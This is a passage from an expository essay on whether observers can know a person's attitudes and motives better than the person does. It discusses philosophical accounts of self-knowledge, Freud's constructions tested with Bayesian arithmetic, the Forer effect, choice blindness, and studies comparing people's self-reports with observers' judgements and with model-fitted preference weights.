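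Moran contrasts this with someone who learns about her own attitude as an observer would. A woman may accept on her therapist's evidence that she resents her brother, without being able to see anything he did that would justify it. She knows about the resentment but can't yet endorse it as her own view of him. The case also raises a problem for Moran's account. Suppose she thinks carefully and decides that her brother did nothing wrong, but her resentment continues and she keeps ignoring his calls. To find out whether she still resents him, she would do better to look at the calls she has ignored than to think again about what he did.

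In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Peter Carruthers argues that people have no special route to their own attitudes and interpret themselves with the same mental faculty they use to interpret others. On his account, this faculty has no direct access to their judgements and decisions, so people must infer these from what they say and do, the situation they are in, and things only they are aware of, such as bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech. They have more evidence than an observer, but they interpret it in the same kind of way. Much of his evidence comes from experiments in which people confidently give false accounts of why they acted.

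The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle had defended a similar view in *The Concept of Mind*. Davidson quotes his remark that a man's conversation surprises his wife less than it did when she was his fiancée. Ryle thought the man's advantage over his wife was of the same sort as her advantage over her earlier self. Davidson allows that we sometimes learn what we think from what we say, and cites a little girl who asked, "How can I know what I think till I see what I say?" But he thinks Ryle was wrong about the usual case, because Davidson himself normally knows what he thinks before he speaks, without consulting any evidence.

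Carruthers answers that we don't notice ourselves interpreting when somebody speaks to us in our own language, and we might interpret ourselves just as quickly and unconsciously. So the impression that we need no evidence is only a weak objection to his view. It is still hard to believe that the organiser has to work out which reading of "Who do you want to help?" she has in mind. But if Carruthers is right, the observer's task is much easier than on the other accounts. A wife who hears her husband banging the plates may have less evidence than he has and still interpret it better.

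Krista Lawlor's *Knowing What One Wants* (2009) describes a kind of self-interpretation that seems much more familiar. A woman named Katherine wonders whether she wants another child. As she puts away clothes her son has outgrown, she finds herself lingering over memories of him as a newborn. When a friend announces she is pregnant, Katherine notices something like envy. She infers from these reactions that she does want another child. She could not have settled the question just by deciding that having another child would be good, because people don't always want what they think is good.

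A woman's husband might notice her lingering over her son's baby clothes and conclude that she wants another baby before she reaches that conclusion herself. She has more evidence than he does, since he can't see her memories and may not know about the envy she feels. But she can misread the evidence too. Perhaps she misses her son's first year and doesn't want another baby. On Lawlor's account, knowing what one wants can take time and effort, and someone asked too early may sincerely give the wrong answer.

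### How far the authority reaches

The traveller has the best claim to authority when she says what she is now thinking or what she now intends to ask for. Davidson and Moran would give her a special standing here that an observer can't share, and even Carruthers would grant that she normally has better evidence. If the assistant thinks she is asking for a hotel when she sincerely says she is asking for a flight, it has almost certainly misunderstood her. But she is less well placed to know one part of her intentions. In Davidson's example, someone who intends to lock a door by turning a key has direct authority about whether she wants to lock it and believes the key will do so, but less about whether that desire and belief cause her to turn it.

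A speaker has a weaker claim to know what her words apply to than what she means by them. Suppose she asks for a direct flight because she doesn't want to stop on the way. Airlines also call a flight "direct" if it stops to pick up passengers and continues under the same flight number. A booking clerk who knows this understands better than she does what the word covers in the timetable. But if he relies on that definition to sell her a flight that stops in Los Angeles, he has misunderstood her, even though he used the word correctly.

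Statements about lasting values are also open to correction. Davidson allows that people can be wrong about their own beliefs and desires, because these are dispositions, which show themselves in various ways over time. When the traveller says she values thrift, she is an authority on whether she now approves of it. But if she has bought the most expensive ticket on every trip for ten years, a friend could reasonably wonder how much thrift matters to her.

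People have the least authority about their motives, the causes of their choices and their future reactions. If a traveller says she chose an airline for its prices, she is making a claim about cause and effect, and a familiar logo may have influenced her more. Davidson accepts that people also lack direct authority about their unconscious attitudes. But he notes that psychoanalysts often regard an attitude as solidly shown to have been there before only when the patient eventually recognises it without having to infer it. This restores some of the patient's authority, though a patient can also come to recognise in herself whatever a persuasive analyst has suggested. Forecasting a reaction doesn't require the person's agreement. An airport cleaner who has watched hundreds of people try to sleep on terminal benches might well predict how the traveller will feel after a night there better than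 she can, without knowing anything about her.

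## How a claim to know someone better can be tested

Tom says he is applying to law school because he wants to be a lawyer. His sister Ruth thinks he wants to please their father, who is a judge. Ruth could test her reading by telling Tom about it and seeing whether he accepts it. She could also predict what he will choose next, wait to see whether he regrets becoming a lawyer, or look for a record of what he did before anyone raised the question. If their father stopped caring about Tom's career, she could see whether Tom stopped caring too. Tom can't settle the disagreement by repeating the reason Ruth disputes, nor can Ruth settle it by pointing out that people are often mistaken about their motives.

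The result of any of these tests supports Ruth's reading only if it was more likely on her reading than on Tom's. If he sends off the application, she has learnt nothing, since he would have sent it on either reading. An expert observer with a theory to defend can easily forget this. One of the longest arguments about the problem concerns psychoanalysis, the treatment Sigmund Freud developed in Vienna from the 1890s. In psychoanalysis, an analyst tries to uncover wishes and memories that the patient has repressed, or kept out of consciousness.

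### Whether the person agrees

In "Constructions in Analysis" (1937), Freud replied to a well-known scientist who had accused analysts of playing "Heads I win, tails you lose" with their patients. The scientist's complaint was that the analyst counts as right whether the patient accepts or rejects what the analyst says about him, because a rejection is treated as resistance to the truth. The paper is about a kind of claim Freud calls a construction, in which the analyst tells the patient about a piece of his early history that he has forgotten. For example, the analyst might say that the patient thought he had his mother to himself until a baby arrived, and that his feelings towards her have been mixed ever since.

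Freud admits that a "No" doesn't usually make him give up a construction, but says that a "Yes" doesn't satisfy him either. A patient may agree because the construction is correct, or because agreeing helps him hide something else. Freud thinks a "No" is even weaker evidence, because the patient occasionally just disagrees but is far more often resisting, and something other than the construction may have provoked the resistance. So he says only that a denial is compatible with the construction being correct, not that it confirms it. From a denial, he thinks an analyst can safely conclude only that the construction is incomplete. This still protects the construction rather well, because an analyst who follows the advice will usually add to his story after a denial instead of dropping it.

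Some simple arithmetic shows what a denial could be worth. Suppose that a construction is as likely to be true as false before the patient says anything, so that its probability is 0.5. Suppose also that patients deny 60% of true constructions, because they resist them, and 90% of false ones. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the construction is true after a denial is:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4

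The denial is only slight evidence against the construction, because these patients deny so much that is true. If the patient agrees instead, the probability that the construction is true rises to 0.20 / 0.25, or 0.8.

A denial supports a construction only if patients deny true constructions more often than false ones. An analyst who counts a denial as support should therefore count agreement as evidence against the construction. Suppose a construction has a 0.5 probability of being true, and patients deny 95% of true constructions and 90% of false ones. A denial then raises the probability to 0.475 / 0.925, or about 0.51. But these patients accept only 5% of true constructions and 10% of false ones, so agreement lowers it to 0.025 / 0.075, or about 0.33.

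If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, they can't both confirm the construction. Before the patient answers, the probability that the construction is correct must equal the average of its probabilities after each answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. So if one answer would raise the probability, the other must lower it. Likewise, if a "No" is no evidence, a "Yes" isn't either.

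Freud could escape this result, because he describes a third response. When an analyst offers a wrong construction, he says, the patient typically remains untouched and answers neither "Yes" nor "No". If that is true, both answers could count in favour of a construction, as long as indifference counted against it. But Freud also says that if a patient doesn't react and nothing further develops, the analyst may conclude that he has made a mistake. An analyst using this method would not detect a wrong construction that the patient eagerly accepted, so the method can't show that wrong constructions leave patients untouched. Some analysts still share Freud's confidence. In *Freud's Truth*, Rybnicki (2026) writes that as long as the analyst gives priority to the patient's words, the worst that can happen is that a construction has no effect.

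Freud put more trust in indirect confirmation, such as a patient saying "I didn't ever think that", following a "Yes" with new memories that extended the construction, or producing associations that resembled it. He gave an example from outside analysis. A colleague brought his wife to see him because she was refusing to sleep with her husband, and Freud warned her about the likely consequences. The colleague suddenly remarked that an Englishman in whom Freud had diagnosed a brain tumour had died "too". Nobody had mentioned any other death, so Freud took the "too" to mean that he was right about the marriage as well. This may be a good guess, but it is another interpretation and needs testing as much as the first one.

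A patient who has just heard that he resented a baby will naturally think about the baby, so any new memories that follow may be weaker evidence than they seem. Freud compared the analyst to an archaeologist who reconstructs a building from its ruins, and thought the analyst had the advantage because nothing in the mind is ever completely destroyed. But the archaeologist also has an important advantage, because guessing where a wall ran doesn't put stones there for him to dig up. Freud thought people had enormously exaggerated the danger of suggestion, and said he had never misused suggestion in his practice. He could have tested this by offering some patients constructions that he had made up, and asking a colleague who didn't know which ones were false to count the memories that followed.

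### Thirty-nine identical portraits

The American psychologist Bertram Forer ran roughly this kind of test on his own students and described it in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). A night-club graphologist had offered to read Forer's handwriting and argued that graphology must be scientific because his clients confirmed his readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same confirmation without looking at anyone's handwriting.

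Forer gave a personality questionnaire to the 39 students in his introductory class. A week later he handed each of them a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. All the sketches were the same. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a news-stand astrology book. They included "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and "Security is one of your major goals in life". He asked the students to rate, from zero to five, how well the sketch revealed their basic personality characteristics. Sixteen gave it five, eighteen gave it four, four gave it three and one gave it two, for an average of 4.3. *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985), a review of later research on the effect, reports the same average. On average, the students marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true of themselves.

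Thirty-eight of the students agreed that they had a tendency to be critical of themselves, and all of them may have been right. Their mistake was to think that the questionnaire had revealed this. People will agree with a statement that is true of nearly everyone, whether or not the observer knows anything about them. The student who liked the sketch least accepted only five statements and gave it two out of five, but still gave the questionnaire four.

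Forer tested a single class, and the students had good reason to trust him as their teacher. He had no second group with genuine sketches, so we can't tell whether those would have scored higher. In a fairer test, each student would get five sketches, one based on his own answers, and try to pick it out. About eight of the 39 would succeed by luck. If thirty succeeded, the questionnaire must have captured differences between them.

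This version would work well for an observer who claims only to have better words for what someone already knows, like the shop assistant who describes the colour of a customer's car. It doesn't help Ruth much, because she thinks Tom is wrong about himself. If she is right, he might sincerely reject the correct sketch. He might also accept a false one because she is persuasive, as Kate did when her therapist told her she distrusted her mother. If someone agrees only after the observer has argued for his reading, the argument may have produced the agreement.

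### Whether things turn out well

Freud had already accepted much of this in his *Introductory Lectures on Psychoanalysis*, delivered in 1916 and 1917. Patients develop strong feelings about their analyst, which Freud thought they had transferred from earlier relationships, and he admits that without these feelings they would not listen to the analyst's arguments. He therefore expects his audience to object that analysts put their discoveries into patients' minds. He replies that a doctor can easily turn a patient into a disciple who shares the doctor's mistaken beliefs, but that this changes only what the patient thinks and does not affect the illness. He argues that the patient will resolve his conflicts only if what he is told to look for "corresponds with what actually does exist in him". In another translation, the analyst's ideas must "tally with what is real in him", so philosophers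 call this the Tally Argument.

If Freud is right, we can judge an analyst's interpretation of a patient by its results. On his view, if the patient recovers and stays well, the analyst must have understood him, whatever the patient said at the time.

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum made this argument famous by attacking it in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). He thought it assumed that only psychoanalysis can give patients correct insight into the unconscious causes of their neurosis, and that they can't be cured without this insight. Together, these premises imply that nobody recovers from a neurosis without treatment and that no other treatment cures one. But people do recover without treatment, and other therapies seem to help. Grünbaum concluded that recovery doesn't show that an interpretation was true, because the patient might have recovered anyway or through the analyst's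 influence.

Freud's lectures contain evidence against the second premise. Before he invented psychoanalysis, he treated patients by hypnotizing them and telling them that their symptoms would go away. He complains that the results were unreliable and usually didn't last, but he also says that now and then he achieved complete and lasting success with little difficulty. Those patients recovered without any insight into repressed wishes. Freud also complains that when he cured a very difficult case, people would say that the patient "would have got well of himself after all this time". He put this down to prejudice, but he needed to rule out that possibility, and he could have done so only by following similar patients who were untreated or treated differently. He declined to publish figures on his successes because he thought the cases were too different to count together and that too little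 time had passed to tell whether the cures would last.

Some philosophers think Grünbaum misread the argument. John Greenwood (1996), in *Freud's 'Tally' Argument, Placebo Control Treatments, and the Evaluation of Psychotherapy*, takes Freud to be claiming what follows if psychoanalysis works for the reasons its theory gives, not that nothing else works. Greenwood agrees that Freud never established the claim empirically, but credits him with distinguishing whether a therapy works from why it works, a distinction researchers often neglect. Grünbaum admired Freud for seeing the problem of suggestion so clearly and called him "a sophisticated methodologist", though Derksen (1992), in *Does the Tally Argument Make Freud a Sophisticated Methodologist?*, disputes that description. None of this justifies inferring from a patient's recovery that an interpretation was correct. If 60% of patients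 recover after a correct interpretation and 60% after an incorrect one, recovery is no evidence of which they received.

Observers who aren't trying to cure anybody often appeal to results in a similar way. If Tom is miserable after five years as a lawyer, Ruth may feel that she was right. But he might be miserable because his firm is badly run, or because he hadn't known how much of the job is paperwork. People can also dislike something they wanted very much once they get it. If he is happy, he may have grown to love a career he chose for his father's sake. He also can't compare his life with the one he would have had as a teacher. His regret would be much better evidence that he would have been happier teaching, which is not what Ruth claimed.

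We also can't rely on people's later accounts of what they thought. Three weeks after his demonstration, when the students knew that he had fooled them, Forer asked the 32 who were present to write down from memory the ratings they had given. Sixteen had given the sketch a five, but only eight of them remembered doing so. The other eight remembered a lower rating, and no student remembered a higher rating than they had given. If Tom hates the law, he may likewise remember never really wanting it, even if he did.

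### Predictions and records

Ruth could write down her predictions about Tom's choices, seal them in an envelope and later compare them with what he did. If he heard them before choosing, he might do something else to annoy her, or her confidence might influence him. A prediction can also clearly fail, unlike an explanation she thinks of afterwards.

A prediction may also succeed without any understanding of Tom. If nine out of ten people with an offer from a law school accept it, anyone can be right 90% of the time by predicting that everyone will accept. Overall accuracy can also hide serious mistakes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two equally large groups, one of which chooses option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that mixes up the two groups still correctly predicts that half of all the answers will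 be A. Ruth could make the same mistake about Tom if she correctly predicts that he orders fish at half his lunches, but thinks he orders it when he is alone, when in fact he orders it with clients.

Even an accurate prediction about a particular choice may not support the reading behind it over another. Forer points out that the same prediction can follow from contradictory premises, and cites a study in which people who read case histories made identical predictions for different reasons. Ruth and Tom, for example, would both predict that he will work hard for his exams.

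Some readings of a person fit whatever happens. In *A century of psychoanalysis*, a 1998 lecture, Grünbaum notes that Freud thought people universally tend to forget what is disagreeable, but also conceded that distressing things are particularly hard to forget. Both are probably true of some memories, but unless an analyst can say in advance which memories a patient will lose, he can explain anything the patient remembers or forgets. Grünbaum thinks Freud never dealt with this problem adequately.

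Even if Ruth avoids all these problems and predicts Tom's behaviour extremely well, she might not know what he values. A man who has sworn to give up biscuits may eat them at eleven o'clock most nights, and his flatmate could predict this better than he can. But the flatmate could not conclude from this that the man values biscuits more than his resolution. That might be true, or he might be tired at eleven o'clock and wish that someone would hide the tin. The prediction comes true either way, so even a perfect record of such predictions would not show which he values more.

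We can also test a reading against evidence that neither the observer nor the person produced for the purpose, such as old letters, bank statements or other people's memories. Ruth might discover that when Tom was fifteen he spent his school holidays in the public gallery of the local court. This would suggest that he was interested in the law before anybody asked him about his career, though if their father was the judge there, Tom may only have wanted to see him. Ruth would also have to look just as hard for evidence against her reading, and she should not count the letters that gave her the idea.

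Freud's lectures include a case in which such evidence turned up many years too late. A girl who was afraid to go out or to stay at home alone told him that she had noticed signs of affection between her mother and a wealthy family friend. She then began to insist that only her mother could protect her from her fear, and tried to stop her leaving the house. The mother concluded that her daughter had fallen ill to keep her away from her lover, ended the treatment, and sent the girl to a home for nervous patients. Years later, a colleague told Freud that the affair was common knowledge. This is good evidence that the girl had been right about her mother, but much weaker evidence about why she fell ill, because she could have known about the affair and been afraid of the street for some other reason.

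Freud thought he also had independent evidence for his theory as a whole. He believed that patients with paranoia and dementia praecox, an old name for schizophrenia, formed no attachment to their doctors and so could not be influenced by suggestion. He reported that their fantasies matched what he had found in his other patients. Even if he was right about suggestion, he interpreted the fantasies himself, and he already believed the theory.

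### Changing something that matters on only one reading

The case of another of Freud's hypnotic patients provides more decisive evidence. A short treatment had completely removed her symptoms, but they came back unchanged when she turned against him, unfairly in his view. He removed them again after they were reconciled, and they returned when she became hostile a second time. We would expect this pattern if she was well only because of her feelings towards him, whereas her opinion of him should have made no difference if hypnosis had removed the cause of her illness. Freud did not arrange these changes in their relationship, and she is only one patient, but her symptoms followed the relationship several times in both directions.

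Freud thought that analysis would pass the same test. An analyst is supposed to help the patient see through his attachment to the analyst and dissolve it by the end of treatment, and Freud argued that if the patient stays well after that, his recovery can't depend on suggestion. It is reasonable to look for this, but the analyst himself decides when the attachment is over. People also often keep beliefs they accepted out of admiration for someone long after the admiration has gone.

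Tom and Ruth can do something similar if their father announces that he would be just as proud of a teacher. Suppose each reading starts with a probability of 0.5. If Tom wants to be a lawyer, there is perhaps a 10% chance that he will now withdraw his application, since people sometimes change their minds. If he wants to please his father, the chance might be 70%. If he withdraws, the probability that Ruth is right rises to 0.35 / 0.40, or about 0.88. If he goes ahead, it falls to 0.15 / 0.60, or 0.25. Sending off the application in the first place would have left it at 0.5.

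These numbers depend on Tom believing what his father says. He may suspect his father is only being kind, and apply anyway to please him. Or he may have wanted only his father's approval at first and have since become fascinated by contract law, in which case his decision to carry on is evidence of his motives now but not of those he had when he applied. There could also be a third reading that neither of them has considered. Perhaps Tom was afraid of disappointing his father, and feels free for the first time to admit that he doesn't know what he wants to do.

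We can sometimes test a theory about people in general by observing what happens as society changes. *Adolf Grünbaum Psychoanalytic Epistemology* explains that Grünbaum disagreed with the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that nothing could count as evidence against psychoanalysis. Grünbaum thought that Freud's theory was testable but that Freud's evidence for it was poor. In a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, he recalls proposing a test of Freud's view that repressed homosexual desire causes paranoia. If people repress the desire because of a social taboo, paranoia should become rarer as the taboo weakens. Researchers could look for such a decline without asking any patient to accept an interpretation. They would have to rule out changes in how doctors diagnose paranoia, and a decline would not show whether repressed desire caused any particular patient's illness.

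Even if Tom withdraws his application the day after his father's announcement, Ruth learns more about what moved him than about what he values. He may be ashamed that his father's opinion sways him so much, and wish he had the nerve to apply anyway. In that case Ruth was right about why he applied, but she would be wrong to tell him he never cared about the law.

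## What studies find about people's knowledge of their own motives

Nobody can observe what one person would have chosen without a particular influence, but psychologists can test an influence across a group. They change one thing that might affect a choice for half the people in a study, see whether it makes a difference, and then ask the participants whether it did. In the best-known studies of this kind, participants judged this very badly, and outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation explained the participants' behaviour about as well as the participants did. Some newer studies have found that people know a good deal about how they choose, and more than observers can work out from watching them.

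### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study they disguised as a consumer survey. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected them, virtually everyone denied it, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer".

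Position must have influenced some of these people, but we can't tell which, because about a quarter of them would have picked the right-hand pair by chance. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may habitually hold off on choosing the things they see first. If so, a woman who said she liked the knit could have been right that she was looking for a good knit, and wrong only about why the last pair's knit seemed better. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that people might have denied the influence to avoid looking silly.

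In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. On average, cues like this raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. When the students explained their answers, they almost never mentioned the word pairs and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide". But half of the expected answers would have come up without any cue, so a student who gave that explanation may well have been right.

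People can also get cause and effect backwards. Students watched one of two interviews with a teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one and cold in the other, but his accent was much the same in both. Most students who saw the friendly version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version insisted that these features had made them dislike him. In another study, someone ran a power saw in the hall during a film. The noise had no detectable effect on the audience's ratings, but 55% said it had lowered at least one of theirs.

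These examples may exaggerate how often people are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations where they expected mistakes. Surprisingly, most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect did influence them. So two psychologists specialising in the subject could not predict the causes of people's behaviour any better than the people themselves could report them.

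Nisbett and Wilson argue that people usually explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by remembering how they made it. A guest who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have reasoned that people generally enjoy parties when they like the other guests, and then checked that none of his enemies came. An outsider could have done nearly all of the same reasoning.

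Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea by asking women to read an application for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The versions varied in whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and some participants expected to meet her. Participants rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how far each of the five factors had influenced each rating. Observers did not see the application and only answered questions such as how knowing that somebody was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

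The researchers calculated the real effect of the coffee by comparing the average ratings of participants who had read about it with those of participants who had not. For ratings of intelligence, the correlation with the real effects of the five factors was 0.94 for participants' reports and 0.98 for observers' guesses. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.) For the other ratings, participants' reports matched the real effects poorly, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. Observers' guesses were about as inaccurate, and they closely resembled the participants' reports.

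Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. This is a good test, but their experiment applied it only to averages. Each participant read only one version of the application, so nobody could measure how the coffee had affected her individually. If half of the participants warmed to clumsy people, the other half were equally put off by them, and they all knew this about themselves, the average effect of the coffee and the average report would both be zero. An observer who guessed that the coffee made no difference would be right about the average and wrong about every participant.

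### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but complained that no research programme was continuing its work. They had devised a method that could detect when an individual gave a false reason.

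In the original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and sometimes asked the participant to explain the choice. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13%) when they happened. Including switches that participants said afterwards they had noticed, the total was no more than 26%. Participants were no more likely to notice a switch when the two faces looked very different.

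Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. For example, a man who had chosen a blonde woman might say he liked her dark hair. Others praised a smile while holding a photograph of the woman who wasn't smiling, evidently still describing their original choice. Independent raters found the explanations for switched photographs just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for unswitched ones. *This is the person you selected* (2014) reports that when participants heard such a switch described, the vast majority were confident they would notice it.

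Other researchers have replicated the effect, which Johansson and his colleagues call choice blindness, but detection rates vary widely. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants detected 34% of switches between neutral faces and 18% of switches between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 participants detected 107 of 264 changes to their ratings (about 41%). *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that about 10% of adolescents pointed out a change at the time, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed one.

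These adolescents may have noticed the change and kept quiet, or they may have claimed to have noticed it because they felt foolish. To find out which, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues measured people's pupils, which widen when a person is surprised (*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, 2025). In two experiments, 64 people chose between pictures on a screen, and the computer showed them the wrong picture on eight of 30 trials. Their pupils widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they reported it, and many later said they had noticed switches without mentioning them. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people generally detect the change but are reluctant to say so.

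This goes a little too far, because a wider pupil shows that the person reacted to the wrong picture, but he could react without realising what was wrong with it. People who hear about the switches afterwards may also overestimate how many they noticed. The very low detection rates still deserve some suspicion. The experimenters never asked participants to report mistakes, and few people want to accuse a researcher of cheating, so some may have noticed a switch and kept quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that his interviews with participants ruled this out. Some evidence from eyewitness studies supports him. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018) warned witnesses that mistakes were possible, which should have made it easier to speak up. The witnesses detected switches sooner but not more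 often.

If even a few participants were fooled, people can confidently give a reason that played no part in their choice. But this doesn't show that their explanations are normally false. The experimenter misled participants about which face they had chosen, and someone who is wrong about what he chose will naturally be wrong about why he chose it. A participant could know why he preferred the face he chose and still give a bad explanation when asked about the other one. The explanation may also become true later, since *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that people sometimes come to like the option they were wrongly given. The experimenter knew which face each participant had chosen but didn't know the reason for the choice.

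### What friends can see

Friends know a person far better than an experimenter does, so they should have a better chance of knowing the person better than the person does. Vazire (2010) proposed in *Who Knows What About a Person* that whether they do depends on the trait. Her self-other knowledge asymmetry model predicts that people are the best judges of their own traits when these are hard for others to observe, such as anxiety. It predicts that others are better judges of traits that are very desirable or undesirable, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake to judge these fairly in themselves.

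Vazire asked 165 participants to rate themselves, and collected ratings of each participant from four friends and up to four strangers. *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge*, her National Humanities Center essay, explains that she used behaviour in the laboratory as a measure of the truth that did not depend on anyone's ratings. To measure anxiety, for example, she filmed people giving a stern-looking experimenter a speech about what they liked and disliked about their own bodies. Coders then looked for signs such as nervous movements of the hands and mouth.

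People judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, and friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity. There was no difference for talkativeness and assertiveness. That result is consistent with the model but not with the essay's suggestion that people who know us well should be better judges of our visible behaviour than we are, since both traits are highly visible. In an earlier study, Vazire and the psychologist Matthias Mehl had people wear a sound recorder for four days. Participants and those close to them were about equally accurate overall, though participants were better at saying how much they argued, and those close to them were better at saying how often the participants went to class.

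Friends' ratings of intelligence rank people more accurately than self-ratings do, but friends also overestimate it. Suppose two people have IQs of 115 and 105. Their friends put them at 135 and 125, and both put themselves at 110. The friends are off by 20 points each time and the self-ratings by only five, but only the friends' ratings show which person is more intelligent. Averaging several friends' ratings gives them a further advantage over a single self-rating, because some of the individual errors cancel out.

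Evidence from a much larger number of people supports the idea that observers can add to what people report about themselves. In *An Other Perspective on Personality* (2010), Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones combined results from 263 samples totaling more than 44,000 people. Ratings by others predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did. Observers who saw a person often were somewhat more accurate, but a large improvement required knowing the person intimately. Intimacy helped most with traits that are hard to see and very little with traits that attract praise or blame.

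These results don't show that friends understand people's motives, since a colleague can correctly rate Tom as hard-working without knowing why he works so hard. Vazire herself thinks people typically know their own hopes, fears and preferences better than anyone else does, but sometimes get them wrong.

### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge of preferences more directly in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of hypothetical rental homes, each described in a table by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, they reported how much they had cared about each attribute. Another group chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

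To score the reports, the researchers first had to work out from the choices how much weight each person gave to each attribute. The basic idea is easy to see with two attributes. Suppose home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.4 and 0.9. If a woman gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, the homes are worth:

A: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.64

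B: 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.48

She should therefore prefer A. If she weights both attributes at 0.5, A is worth 0.50 and B is worth 0.65, so she should prefer B.

People don't always choose what they value most, so the model only makes the better home more likely to win. The probability that she chooses A is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

V_A and V_B are the values of the two homes, and β measures how consistently she follows them. If β is 10, she has an 83% chance of choosing A with the first set of weights and an 18% chance with the second, so choosing A is about 4.6 times as likely with the first set. One choice is only limited evidence about her weights, but a hundred choices between varied homes can be enough to estimate them fairly well.

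Many people take shortcuts instead of weighing everything like this. Some decide on one attribute alone, or treat all the attributes they care about as equally important. Others notice only which home is better on each attribute, and ignore how much better it is. Morris and colleagues fitted six models to each person's choices, covering the full calculation and the possible combinations of these shortcuts. The full calculation fit best for only 40% of participants. Earlier researchers had assumed that everybody used it, which may have made people look more ignorant of how they chose than they were. When Morris and colleagues tested their method on simulated people with known weights, it recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts in more than 80% of cases.

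They then calculated, for each real participant, the correlation between the nine weights she reported and the nine that best fitted her choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes relied on one attribute and could get a correlation of 1 by naming it. Without them, the averages for homes were 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly said which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

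Morris and colleagues then ran the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed, this time on individuals. They showed each observer all the choices that one of the original participants had made. He had to look at each pair of homes for seven seconds, see which one she chose and press the same button. He then answered the same questions about her that she had answered about herself. The researchers paid observers more for accurate answers, but had not done so for the original participants.

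The observers were paid strangers who saw every choice, but they knew less about the choices than the people who made them. Their average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, lower than the choosers' by 0.17 and 0.25. They were also less likely to identify the right combination of shortcuts. They still got some things right, especially with homes, so some of what people know about their choices is available to anybody who watches closely.

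This would have surprised most experts. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation between reported and fitted weights. Their average guess was 0.44. Only three guessed 0.80, and none guessed higher. Senior faculty did worst, with an average of 0.32. But the experts predicted, on average, that 36% of people would describe their shortcuts correctly, which was almost exactly right.

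We can't conclude that people simply looked inward and saw the weights. A woman who remembers hating her flat above a busy road could infer that traffic mattered to her, and her observer doesn't have this memory. Morris and colleagues think such explanations are unlikely to account for the whole difference. Participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the person in age, sex and other respects. But someone facing a hundred tables may also tell herself early on to choose the biggest home, and later remember that instruction. That would fit Carruthers's view that people interpret themselves partly from inner speech that others can't hear.

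The choices were also unusually easy to describe. Participants saw each potential home as a list of nine attributes in a table, which few people do in ordinary life, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Their accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and those who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate than the rest.

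Morris and colleagues treat the model's fitted weights as the truth, so they count a person as wrong wherever her report disagrees with the model. The study therefore can't show that people know their own weights better than the model does, which matters a great deal for anyone who wants a machine to learn what people value. Morris and colleagues point out that errors in the model would make people look less accurate than they are, so they regard their accuracy estimates as a minimum. The study does show that a person can know her own weights better than human observers who have seen the same choices as the model.

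### Motives people would like to have

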